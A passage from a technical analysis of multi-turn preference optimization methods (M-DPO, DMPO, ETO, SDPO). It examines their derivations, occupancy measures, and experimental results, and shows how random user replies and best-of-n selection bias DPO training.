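| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

M-DPO was ahead in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the sampling error of one score is about a point. A single comparison would therefore not mean much, but eight in the same direction are fairly convincing. Xiong and colleagues suggest that predicting interpreter messages harms reasoning, and cite a case where badly written code produced a long, abnormal output. DPO without the mask also improved every model, so most of the gain over supervised fine-tuning did not depend on masking.

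The other ablations used Gemma-1.1-7B. Of three penalty coefficients, 0.1 did best. A coefficient of 0.01 gave 81.7 percent on GSM8K and 50.1 percent on MATH, and 0.5 gave 82.8 and 49.7. Xiong and colleagues explain that a weak penalty helped most in the first round but made later samples less varied. Sampling only from the current model lowered the scores to 83.1 and 49.5. Cutting trajectories per problem from 30 to 12 made almost no difference. Cutting them to 6 gave 82.0 and 49.2, because many problems no longer had both a correct and an incorrect trajectory to pair.

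Preference training mainly made the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. When the researchers gave each model more than 16 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the trained and untrained models performed about equally well.

These experiments support the masked loss, but they depart from the derivation. With a utility of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the Bradley-Terry model implies that a correct trajectory beats an incorrect one 73 percent of the time. The answer checker labeled the correct trajectory the winner every time, so the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap in log-ratios grows. The resulting policy therefore depends on when training stops, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint using 1,000 held-out problems. In slides on the work, Xiong and colleagues question whether the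 Bradley-Terry model is reasonable beyond chat.

The derivation also assumes one fixed reference policy, but the best results came from replacing it with the latest model after each round. With the original reference policy throughout, Gemma-1.1-7B reached 79.9 percent on GSM8K and 48.0 percent on MATH, below DPO without the mask. Xiong and colleagues suspect that updating the reference policy helped because it effectively removes the penalty over successive rounds. This would suit mathematics, where checking an answer gives a more accurate reward than judging a chat.

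## Comparing segments and whole sessions: occupancy measures and equal lengths

To avoid normalizers that depend on the state, Shi and colleagues changed the penalty so that the same constant Z would apply to every prefix. Their method, direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), penalizes the model for reaching different states than the reference policy does, as well as for replying differently in them. *SDPO* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) kept this penalty but cut the two conversations being compared to the same length, so that Z would appear equally often in each. Both derivations use a formula for the optimum that policies usually cannot satisfy. DMPO's loss is still correct in one case, but SDPO's does not follow from its premises.

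### Occupancy measures

The state-action occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each combination of prefix and reply:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T) · Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π)

Here T is the number of replies the model makes, t counts them from zero, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later turns less weight. The fraction in front makes the values sum to one. A policy gives the probability of a reply given a prefix, whereas the occupancy measure also depends on how often the model reaches that prefix.

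If the user in the ambiguous-request example always answers the model's question, the reference policy chooses "answer now" and "ask" 0.5 times each per conversation on average, ignoring the discount. After asking, it can give a full or a hasty answer, and each occurs 0.25 times per conversation on average.

These numbers can't vary independently. The model can give one of the later answers only if it asked first, so the visits to those two answers must add up to the visits to the question. In general, the visits to a prefix must equal the visits to the reply before it, multiplied by γ and by the probability of the outside reply in between. These are the Bellman flow constraints, which *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes are necessary and sufficient for a valid occupancy measure. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) explain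 in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that any measure satisfying them also corresponds to a policy. That policy's probability of choosing a in s is d(s,a) divided by the total visits to s.

Shi and colleagues took the idea from imitation learning. An agent that learns to copy an expert one reply at a time has no guidance once a mistake leads it to a prefix the expert never reached, so its errors compound. A penalty on occupancies should favor replies that lead back to familiar prefixes.

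### From one constant to turn weights

DMPO maximizes the average reward under d^π minus β KL(d^π ‖ d^{π_ref}). Shi and colleagues solve this as DPO does, by reweighting the reference:

d^{π⋆}(s,a) = d^{π_ref}(s,a) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z

Z is now a sum over all pairs of prefix and reply, so it is one number for the entire problem. Rearranging gives r(s,a) = β log(d^{π⋆}(s,a)/d^{π_ref}(s,a)) + β log Z.

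Next, they apply the Bradley-Terry model to the discounted sums of rewards of two trajectories. Each turn adds γ^t β log Z to its trajectory's sum, so a longer trajectory accumulates more of it and the constant does not cancel. To fix this, they multiply each sum by (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T), where T is that trajectory's length. Each sum then contains one β log Z, and the two cancel.

What remains is the ratio of occupancies, which nobody can measure directly. But the discount and the probabilities of the outside replies are the same under both policies, so they drop out:

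log(d^π(s_t,a_t)/d^{π_ref}(s_t,a_t)) = Σ_{k=0}^{t} log(π(a_k|s_k)/π_ref(a_k|s_k))

Both papers print a formula for the occupancy that stops just before the current reply a_t, but DMPO's final weights only come out if a_t is included. Each occupancy ratio contains the log-ratios of all replies so far, so the first reply appears in every term of the sum and the last reply in only one. Collecting the terms gives the DMPO loss:

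−log σ( Σ_t φ(t,T_w) β log(π_θ(a_t^w|s_t^w)/π_ref(a_t^w|s_t^w)) − Σ_t φ(t,T_l) β log(π_θ(a_t^l|s_t^l)/π_ref(a_t^l|s_t^l)) )

φ(t,T) = γ^t (1 − γ^{T−t})/(1 − γ^T)

With four replies and γ close to 1, the weights are about 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With γ = 0.5, they are about 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07. As γ approaches zero, the weights on later replies also approach zero, and DMPO approaches ordinary DPO on the first reply.

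### Checking the closed form

The formula for d^{π⋆} does not use the flow constraints. We can test it at β = 0.5 on the ambiguous request, where asking a question earns no immediate reward.

| Reply | Reference visits | exp(r/β) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now (0.6) | 0.50 | 3.320 | 1.660 |
| Ask (0) | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Full answer after asking (1) | 0.25 | 7.389 | 1.847 |
| Hasty answer after asking (0.5) | 0.25 | 2.718 | 0.680 |

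The values for the two later answers add up to 2.527, about five times the question's 0.5, but no policy can give five answers for every question it asks. Dividing the whole column by Z doesn't change this ratio. Discounting doesn't remove the mismatch either, because it shrinks the later visits and their permitted total by the same factor.

The formula is feasible only if the immediate reward of every reply that continues the conversation equals β log Σ_{a′} π_ref(a′|s′) exp(r(s′,a′)/β) at each prefix s′ that can follow. In the example, the question would need an immediate reward of 0.810. When rewards are never negative and come only with the final reply, the condition fails if any conversation of more than one turn can receive a positive reward. Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on tasks of this kind.

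In a short discussion, the DMPO paper concedes that the optimum may not be achievable for an arbitrary reward, because each new state contains the old one. It still calls DMPO a good approximation and says it is exact "in many cases", but doesn't identify those cases.

*A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) had already shown that, in the solution that respects the constraints, the exponent must contain the advantage, which is the reward plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current one. The formula therefore includes state values again. Finding them requires solving a further optimization problem, as *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out for a broader family of penalties.

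### When DMPO's loss is exact

The loss can still be right even though its derivation is not. Suppose every conversation has exactly T model replies. Putting the expansion of the occupancy ratio into the penalty gives

KL(d^π ‖ d^{π_ref}) = E_π[ Σ_t φ(t,T) log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) ]

This is the earlier penalty on replies, with β replaced by βφ(t,T) at turn t. We can then solve the problem backwards as before. Every prefix again has its own normalizer and soft value, and when outside replies are deterministic, the soft values of later prefixes telescope. Then, for two complete trajectories with a shared start and the same number of replies, the difference in normalized returns equals the difference between the two weighted sums in DMPO's loss. The loss is therefore exact in this case, because the state-dependent normalizers telescope rather than because one constant replaced them.

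The new penalty changes the optimal policy. If we add an empty second turn after an immediate answer, so that every conversation has two turns, the optimal policy asks 55 percent of the time when γ is close to 1, compared with 60 percent under the ordinary penalty. The new penalty counts departures from the reference policy twice as heavily on the first turn as on the second.

When conversations differ in length, the normalization changes which one the model predicts the annotator will prefer. When γ is close to 1, it turns the total reward into an average per turn. Without the empty turn, asking a question and then answering fully earns 1 over two turns, an average of 0.5, while an immediate answer earns 0.6 in one turn. The normalized model predicts that an annotator chooses the immediate answer 52 percent of the time. With total reward instead, the model predicts that the annotator chooses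 the conversation with the question 60 percent of the time.

Kong and colleagues also object to the length normalization because Shi and colleagues never justify it. They further argue that DMPO counts the discount twice, since γ^t already appears in the occupancy measure. This second objection is mistaken, because the γ^t in the occupancy measure cancels in the ratio, leaving only the one in the Bradley-Terry model. That one reflects an assumption that later rewards matter less to the utility being compared, though annotators may not discount this way.

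### ETO and the early experiments

DMPO's main competitor was exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Trial and Error*. ETO first fine-tunes a model on expert trajectories. The model then attempts each training task once, and its trajectory is paired with the expert's if their rewards differ. Training on these pairs improves the model, which can then explore again.

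ETO's loss is plain DPO with the whole trajectory treated as one response to the task instruction. When outside replies are deterministic, telescoping gives exactly ETO's unweighted sum for trajectories of any length, although Kong and colleagues say that ETO lacks a rigorous proof.

Song and colleagues tested ETO in three simulated environments: WebShop, where an agent buys a product that fits a description; ScienceWorld, where it carries out elementary experiments; and ALFWorld, where it does household chores. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, average reward rose from 0.631 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.674 with ETO on WebShop, and from 0.530 to 0.650 on ScienceWorld tasks unlike those in training. Expert trajectories in ScienceWorld average 14.4 turns, so the comparisons there cover many turns.

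Shi and colleagues reran ETO and compared it with DMPO on the same model. They kept expert trajectories as winners and removed losing trajectories with repeated actions or meaningless words.

| Test set | ETO, original | ETO, rerun | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.674 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| ScienceWorld, seen tasks | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen tasks | 0.650 | 0.611 | 0.617 |

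DMPO beat the rerun of ETO on all three test sets, but the gap is large only on seen ScienceWorld tasks, where the original ETO scored higher than both. The supervised model in the rerun also scored lower on those tasks than the original one did (0.568 against 0.674), which may explain the rerun's lower ETO score.

They also trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the noisy losing trajectories. DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.025. It scored lower on the seen ALFWorld tasks with both models, by 0.041 for Llama.

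On WebShop, a small γ worked best with noisy losing trajectories and a large γ with clean ones. The noise tends to come late in a trajectory, where a small γ gives replies little weight. DPO also got worse quickly as noisy losing trajectories became longer, while DMPO remained robust. Shi and colleagues attribute this to length normalization canceling Z, but giving less weight to late, repetitive text would produce the same pattern.

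### How SDPO builds its pairs

Segment-level direct preference optimization (SDPO) trains agents for SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two language models play characters with private goals. One character might want to persuade a friend to go camping when the friend would rather stay in the city. GPT-4o rates how fully each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and the effect on the relationship, from −5 to 5.

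Kong and colleagues see two problems with comparing whole sessions. A failed session may contain many good replies, which training then treats as bad. And if the better session starts from scratch, it may have gone well because the other character behaved differently. Their pipeline addresses both:

1. The agent talks to a copy of itself or to GPT-4o, and the researchers keep sessions with a goal score below 7.
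2. GPT-4o picks the agent's turn that did most to hold the session back.
3. The agent restarts from the history before that turn and completes five new sessions. The best one becomes the positive session if it scores higher than the original.
4. GPT-4o selects the part of the positive session, starting at the branch point, that made it better.
5. The researchers take a segment of the same length from the negative session.

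This produced 1,019 pairs. Three of the researchers checked 40 of the pairs and judged, on average, 27.3 of the branch points correct, 10.7 ambiguous and 2 incorrect. Keeping the best of five sessions can still favor runs in which the other character happened to be cooperative.

The pairs share a prefix at the branch point, so the start term cancels. The turn count includes both speakers' messages. In the camping example, the segment covers turns 3 to 5 and the agent speaks in turns 3 and 5, so a segment of length three contains two replies from the model being trained.

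### Carrying out the substitution

Kong and colleagues start from DMPO's closed form and drop the discount from the Bradley-Terry model. Each reply now contributes one β log Z, so Z cancels between segments with equal numbers of replies. They then replace the occupancies with policy probabilities and arrive at an unweighted sum:

−log σ( Σ_t [ β log(π_θ(a_t^w|s_t^w)/π_ref(a_t^w|s_t^w)) − β log(π_θ(a_t^l|s_t^l)/π_ref(a_t^l|s_t^l)) ] )

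where t runs over the replies in the segment. Direct substitution gives something else. The occupancy ratio at each reply contains the log-ratios of all earlier replies too. Those from before the branch point are the same in both segments and cancel. The first reply after the branch then appears n times in a segment of n replies, the next n − 1 times, and the last once. A typical SDPO segment, with two replies, should have weights 2 and 1. These are DMPO's weights at γ close to 1, multiplied by the number of replies. The unweighted sum agrees with them only when the segment contains a single reply.

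The unweighted loss is derived from the ordinary penalty on replies. That derivation has no constant for each turn, so it doesn't require equal lengths. It does, however, place a condition on where the comparison ends.

### The value at the end of a segment

Under the ordinary penalty and with deterministic outside replies, cutting a conversation short leaves the soft value of the prefix where it stops uncancelled. SDPO usually cuts both conversations, which leaves two such values, and making the segments equally long doesn't make these values equal.

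Using complete sessions avoids the problem. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on this in a reinforcement learning method whose objective needs only the final reward and the value of the initial prompt, not the values of intermediate states.

SOTOPIA's scores describe completed sessions. If both segments stop before their sessions end, the correct difference between their log-ratio sums is the difference between the two end values. SDPO's label instead depends on how the whole sessions turned out, including everything after the cut.

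In one session, the model answers the ambiguous request immediately. In another, it asks a question and then answers hastily. The segments compared are the first reply from each session, so they have the same prefix and the same length. The question's optimal log-ratio is +0.094 and the immediate answer's is −0.116, so the question's should be 0.210 higher. But the session with the question ended with a utility of 0.5, against 0.6 for the immediate answer, so the segment loss pushes the question's log-ratio below the immediate answer's, although asking was the better decision. The mistake was the hasty answer, with a log-ratio of −0.310, which is outside the segment but would be included in a comparison of the whole sessions.

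Truncation does no harm if the outcome is already settled at the cut. Kong and colleagues want to remove pleasantries, and if only pleasantries remain after the cut, the end value equals the final utility. This is plausible for the positive segment, since GPT-4o chooses it to cover the part that mattered. The negative segment gets the same length whether or not its outcome is settled, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some errors or include harmless turns. They removed at least two messages from the end in 845 of the 1,019 pairs.

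### Results on SOTOPIA

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which Kong and colleagues first trained to copy sessions by GPT-4-turbo. DPO trained only on the first reply of each SDPO pair. ETO and DMPO used the same negative sessions but compared them with new sessions sampled from scratch.

| Training | Goal, self-chat | Goal, with GPT-4o | Relationship, self-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 3.05 |
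| DPO | 7.95 | 7.80 | 3.28 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 3.37 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 3.39 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 3.69 |

SDPO was also best with a Mistral model, scoring 8.48 in self-chat, against 8.34 for DMPO, 8.30 for ETO and 8.13 for DPO. Each score comes from a single test run. Kong and colleagues say scores remained stable but give no error bars. If goal scores vary by about two points from task to task, sampling error on the 450 self-chat tasks would be around 0.1. SDPO's lead over DPO is well beyond that, but its lead over ETO is less certain.

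DMPO and ETO use the same training data, so comparing them tests whether a constant Z matters. ETO keeps any constant that results from unequal lengths, while DMPO's normalization removes it. Their scores are nearly identical with both base models, which suggests that removing the constant made little difference.

A simpler possible explanation for SDPO's advantage over DPO is that SDPO trains on more replies. Training with DPO on the first reply hardly changed the gap in probability between the positive and negative segments in later turns, whereas SDPO widened it throughout.

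### Unequal segments and the collapse

Kong and colleagues also varied the segment lengths. The lengths below count both speakers' messages, and the scores are for goals in self-chat.

| Rejected segment | Chosen segment | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Same as chosen | Selected by GPT-4o | 8.56 |
| Everything after the branch | Everything after the branch | 8.19 |
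| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | Training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Training collapsed |

After collapsing, the models could no longer hold a normal conversation. Kong and colleagues read the table as support for their theory, since an uncancelled Z should do more damage when the lengths differ more.

But the theory does not explain why it matters so much which segment is longer. Pairing a rejected segment of one message with a chosen segment of three leaves one uncancelled β log Z inside the logistic function, and swapping the lengths only flips its sign. This constant can change how strongly each pair updates the model, but it is hard to see why one arrangement would produce a mediocre model and the other a model unable to talk.

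The amount of rejected text seems a better explanation. The agent wrote both segments, so they share much of their style and vocabulary. With two rejected replies and one chosen reply, training lowers the probability of this shared material more often than it raises it, and the model may come to avoid ordinary conversation altogether. When chosen replies outnumber rejected ones, the update looks more like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies. This fits the scores, which were 7.77 with one rejected message against three chosen and 7.76 with fine-tuning on the positive sessions alone.

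To tell the explanations apart, a developer could add a single trainable number to the loss for each extra reply. If Z is one constant, that number would absorb it, so Z would not be the cause if training still collapsed.

Using everything after the branch gave 8.19, so the shared branch point alone does not explain SDPO's result. ETO, with sessions sampled from scratch, scored 8.29. Those sessions were slightly better on average than the ones SDPO sampled from the middle, with a best-of-five goal score of 8.78 against 8.62. The improvement came with truncation, which equalizes the lengths and also discards late messages, many of them irrelevant to the outcome. The benefit of removing that noise could outweigh the error from the missing end value.

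The gain from letting GPT-4o choose the length is harder to interpret. GPT-4o chose three messages for 909 of the 1,019 pairs, so its dataset differs from the fixed-length one in only about a tenth of the pairs, yet the score rose from 8.40 to 8.56. Kong and colleagues credit the selection, but ruling out chance would require repeated training runs.

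## What random user replies and tool outputs leave behind

A random user reply can lead to a prefix whose soft value is above or below the expected value when the model spoke. The chance term is the sum of these differences. In the ambiguous-request example, the question was worth 0.55 when the model asked it, so the chance term is +0.45 after a useful reply and −0.55 if the user leaves. Every answer after a useful reply is worth 1, so the optimal policy matches the reference policy there and the answer's log-ratio is zero. The identity then gives the correct utility for all three possible conversations.

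| | Answer now | Ask, useful reply | Ask, user leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value V(s) | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Sum of log-ratios | +0.024 | −0.026 | −0.026 |
| Chance term | 0 | +0.450 | −0.550 |
| Utility | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

If the user replies usefully, asking has a utility 0.4 higher than answering, and if the user leaves, 0.6 lower. The optimal log-ratio for asking is 0.05 lower than for answering in both cases, so the chance term is 0.45 after a useful reply and −0.55 after the user leaves. Users reply usefully with probability 0.55, so the term averages zero over many users. But M-DPO omits it even though it compares individual conversations, where the term is not zero.

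Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, arrived at the same kind of term when they split the total reward of a trajectory into the value of its starting state, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of everything else (luck). In their example, two people buy lottery tickets and only one wins, although neither chose better numbers. They treat the environment as a second player that picks the next state, and define luck as the value of that state minus the average value of the states that could have followed. Their values are expected rewards under a fixed policy instead of soft values, but the formula is otherwise the same. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the split to agents that see only a history of observations, as a model in a conversation does, and luck still averages zero given the history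 and the action.

### How large the chance term can be

Xiong and colleagues write C for the chance term and note that it is usually infeasible to compute directly. They give a bound instead. With probability at least 0.9,

|C| ≤ 4 (σ₁² + … + σ_{H−1}²)^{1/2}

where σ_h² is the variance of the next prefix's soft value, given the prefix and the model's reply at turn h. In the example there is one outside reply, with variance 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so the bound is 1.99. The actual chance term never exceeds 0.55 in size, so the bound is very loose here.

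We can see where the bound comes from if we treat each σ_h² as an average over conversations. Each surprise has mean zero given everything before it, so surprises at different turns are uncorrelated and their variances add. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, then gives the bound with probability at least 0.9 and a factor of about 3.2 instead of 4.

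If every outside reply adds the same variance, the typical size of the chance term grows with the square root of the number of outside replies. This growth has a limit when only the final outcome earns a reward. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) splits the variance of a trajectory's reward into a part from the policy's choices and a part from the environment, each summed over the steps. A final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the environment's part can't exceed that, however long the conversation is. Li uses ordinary expected rewards, so the limit applies only approximately to soft values.

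By the same split, the model's decision accounts for very little of the variation in the example. Under the reference policy, which asks half the time, the variance of the utility is 0.1244. The choice between asking and answering contributes 0.0006 of this, and the user's reply contributes the other 99.5 percent. When the action fully determines the next state, the environment contributes no variance, and all the variation between trajectories comes from the agent's choices.

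Xiong and colleagues say that their loss is biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy in chats where a person or another language model writes the outside messages. The bias exists, but its size also depends on how sharply annotators respond to differences in utility, which the bound on C leaves out.

### Why a zero mean is not enough

Suppose an annotator compares an immediate answer with a conversation that began with a question, and the log-odds of preferring the answer are k times its advantage in utility. The derivation of DPO assumes k = 1. An annotator with k = 1 prefers a conversation with utility 1 to one with utility 0.6 only 60 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for k = 10.

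To keep the calculation simple, suppose the model has only one possible answer after a useful reply, so that answer's log-ratio is always zero. Both conversations that begin with a question then have the same sum of log-ratios, and training has to fit one number to two outcomes. At k = 1 the annotator prefers the immediate answer with probability

0.55 × σ(−0.4) + 0.45 × σ(0.6) = 0.55 × 0.401 + 0.45 × 0.646 = 0.511

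The log-odds of 0.511 are 0.045, slightly below the correct difference in log-ratios of 0.05. For larger k, the correct difference is 0.05k, because multiplying all utilities by k also multiplies the gap between the two soft action values by k.

| k | Answer preferred | Fitted difference | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1% | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 51.6% | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 49.4% | −0.023 | 0.25 |
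| 10 | 45.9% | −0.165 | 0.50 |
| Better outcome always wins | 45.0% | −0.201 | No finite value |

The fitted difference changes sign when k is about 4.5. With k = 10 and β = 0.5, the trained model answers immediately 42 percent of the time, while the optimal policy does so 73 percent of the time. At k = 1, the rates are 52.3 percent for the trained model and 52.5 percent for the optimal policy, so the bias that Xiong and colleagues describe would be too small to notice.

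Averaging preferences is different from averaging utilities. The logistic function is almost straight near zero, so for small k a conversation that is better by 0.6 counts about one and a half times as much as one that is better by 0.4. For large k, both differences fall where the function is nearly flat, so each conversation counts as roughly one win. Asking wins more often, but it loses by more when it loses. In the extreme case, where the better outcome always gets the label, as with answer checkers, asking wins 55 percent of the pairs although its average utility is lower.

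Luck that is symmetric around its mean can weaken the preference for the better decision but can't reverse it. Suppose instead that asking leads to a utility of 1.05 or 0.05 with equal probability. The average is still 0.55, and at k = 10 the fitted difference is +0.014, which has the right sign but is far below the correct 0.5. A reversal requires asymmetric luck, which is common in conversations, for example when a risky reply usually helps a little but occasionally loses the customer.

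*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this result for preferences that depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choice but the learned utility cannot take into account. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such preferences ranks the options by Borda count, which is how often each one wins against the alternatives, instead of by expected utility. Here the user's reply is the hidden context, because the sum of log-ratios is the same whether the user stays or leaves.

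More data of the same kind doesn't help. With a million pairs at k = 10, the fitted difference would be very close to −0.165.

### Keeping the lucky continuations

Developers often sample several continuations and keep the best one, which makes the chance term positive on average. If the model asks the question in five branches, the kept conversation contains a useful reply 98 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.45⁵ = 0.98. Sampling five immediate answers still gives 0.6. Asking the question therefore wins 98 percent of the comparisons, although it is the worse decision.

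This favors risky replies in general. A question that gets a useful reply 20 percent of the time has an expected utility of 0.2, but the best of five such conversations beats an immediate answer in 67 percent of comparisons. With five samples, any question that gets a useful reply more than about 13 percent of the time would win most comparisons.

Selecting low-scoring conversations for repair, as SDPO does, adds a second bias. Suppose a session scored poorly because the user left after the model asked a sensible question. If the model asks the same question in five new branches, at least one will almost certainly turn out better. The resulting pair contains the same model decision on both sides, and only the user's reply improved.

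Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied a similar problem in methods that train an agent to imitate the actions that led to a chosen reward. Their simplest environment has a safe action, which always earns 1, and two gambles, which each lose on average. Among trajectories that earned 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third contain a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. An agent that imitates these trajectories earns −0.17 on average, no matter how many it trains on.

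The selected trajectories misrepresent the environment because they show a gamble always winning, which no policy could achieve. Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a target only if the target is independent of the environment's random outcomes. They tested methods on three tasks with random outcomes, each with a maximum expected return of 1.0.

| Task | Imitating high returns | Paster and colleagues' method |
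|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Their method replaces each trajectory's own return with the average return of similar trajectories. They count conversation among the real tasks that are random, either inherently or because the agent can't observe everything. In the running example, every conversation with a utility of 1 began with a question, so a model that imitates only those conversations would always ask one and get an average utility of 0.55.

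DPO also trains on the losing conversation, so the failures stay in the data if the developer samples pairs without selection. Best-of-five sampling discards most of these failures.

### Credit for replies after a lucky turn

In a longer dialogue, a lucky user turn also changes the training signal for the replies that follow it. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this for reinforcement learning methods that give every reply in a trajectory the same score, the trajectory's reward minus the average reward. At any turn, this score is the sum of three parts: the advantage of the situation the model was already in, the advantage of the reply itself, and the effect of later luck and choices.

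In the example, the average utility under the reference policy is 0.575. A conversation in which the model asks a question, the user gives a useful reply and the model answers has a utility of 1, so the model's question and answer each score 1 − 0.575 = +0.425.

| Part of the score | Question | Answer after the useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Situation before the reply | 0 | +0.425 |
| The reply itself | −0.025 | 0 |
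| What happened afterwards | +0.450 | 0 |
| Total | +0.425 | +0.425 |

The question and the answer get the same large positive score, although asking was slightly worse than answering and every other answer would have done equally well.

DPO shares credit similarly, because its loss depends only on the sum of a conversation's log-ratios. At the start of training, the gradient pushes up every log-ratio in the winning conversation by the same amount. Suppose the model opens both conversations in a pair with the same question, but the user replies usefully in one and leaves in the other. The question's log-ratio cancels, so the model's answer after the useful reply must account for the whole utility gap of 1. At β = 0.5, fitting this gap multiplies the answer's probability by e² ≈ 7.4, for example from 0.01 to 0.074, although the correct multiplier is 1.

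If the data contained every possible answer in the right proportions, much of this effect would cancel, because the answers' probabilities could not all rise together. Real datasets usually contain only one sampled answer per conversation, so its probability can always rise while the probabilities of unsampled wordings fall.

Bad luck has the opposite effect. A customer may return furious about something the model did not cause, and the model may handle the complaint well but still lose the comparison. Training then lowers the probability of all the model's replies in that conversation, including the good ones.

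Comparing replies from the same prefix removes the effect of the earlier conversation but not the effect of chance later on. Li and colleagues acknowledge this noise and point out that it averages to zero. Yet they state in one theorem that differences between branches come from the replies sampled at that turn, which is true only on average. Two branches that ask the same question can end with utilities of 1 and 0. Averaging many branches works in their method because reinforcement learning averages rewards, but DPO passes each outcome through the logistic function before averaging.

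### Which outside replies are deterministic

The chance term is zero in deterministic environments. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give as examples mathematical problem-solving with symbolic verifiers and code execution on deterministic tests. They consider most practical cases of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each result, to be deterministic. The Python interpreter in Xiong and colleagues' experiments is also deterministic.

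A random reply can also leave the chance term at zero, because the term depends only on changes in the soft value. If a search engine returns the same documents in a different order, or a tool adds the current time to its output, the text changes but the soft value probably doesn't. But a missing order number in a user's message can change the soft value a great deal.

Zhu and colleagues separate randomness from change over time. If a simulated tool produces random errors at a fixed rate, the expected value in the chance term is well defined. Live tool APIs (connections to outside services) can also change between runs, and they leave these out of their analysis. A database that other people are editing has the same problem. A query may return different rows tomorrow, so an average over last month's runs may no longer be the right expectation.

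Coding environments also contain some randomness. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of research on agents, contrasts fixed, preprocessed environments with live ones. It describes rStar2-Agent, which addresses noise from tools and the environment during coding, and Search-R1, which masks retrieved text during training to cope with live retrieval. Masking does not remove the chance term, because different search results still lead to prefixes with different values.

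*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tool calls fail at random during reinforcement learning and return a "tool unavailable" error. The agents tolerated occasional failures. At a failure rate of 10 percent, they learned more slowly and less steadily, and they did clearly worse in a test environment without failures. Part of this drop may come from the mismatch between training and testing. The experiment shows that modest tool noise can matter even for a method that averages over it, but it doesn't measure DPO's bias.

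### What repeated runs show

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much agents' results vary from run to run, using 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and their standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output least random. If the problems vary independently, that standard deviation implies an average variance of more than 0.11 per problem, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip.

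The trajectories diverged early, often within the first few percent of tokens, so much of this variation probably came from the model rather than its tools. If so, DPO should learn from it, since the model's different choices led to different results.

In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents diagnosed the causes of system failures three times per case. Agents using the weaker of two models solved between 30 and 36 percent of cases in some attempts but not all, and one of these agents had success rates of 62, 69 and 76 percent in its three passes. With the stronger model, the passes differed by at most 4.5 points. *ORAgentBench* (2026) found modest variation across three runs on operations research tasks, where the largest standard deviation of any success measure was 0.065.

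These figures mix the model's choices with the environment's randomness. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) isolates the model's variation by giving agents ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same call. Measuring the chance term instead requires holding the model's reply fixed while the outside reply varies.

Simulated users vary between runs. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) tested agents that answer questions from health-record databases, with a language model playing the user. For most tasks, the longest and shortest runs with the same instructions differed by one to three user turns. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark, found that raising the simulated user's temperature from 0 to 1 had little effect. Agents passed 71.6 percent of 1,575 trials at the lowest setting and 73.0 percent at the highest, although one domain shifted by 15 points.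 This is evidence that average results can be robust to more varied users, but it provides little information about the chance term, which depends on how much individual conversations differ.

The choice of simulated user matters more. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on which of two Claude models played the user. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept a GPT-5.5 agent fixed and found average rewards from 0.644 to 0.796 across simulated users. Differences this large can change the best decision. In the example, asking would become better than answering if a more cooperative simulator raised the probability of a useful reply from 0.55 to 0.64.

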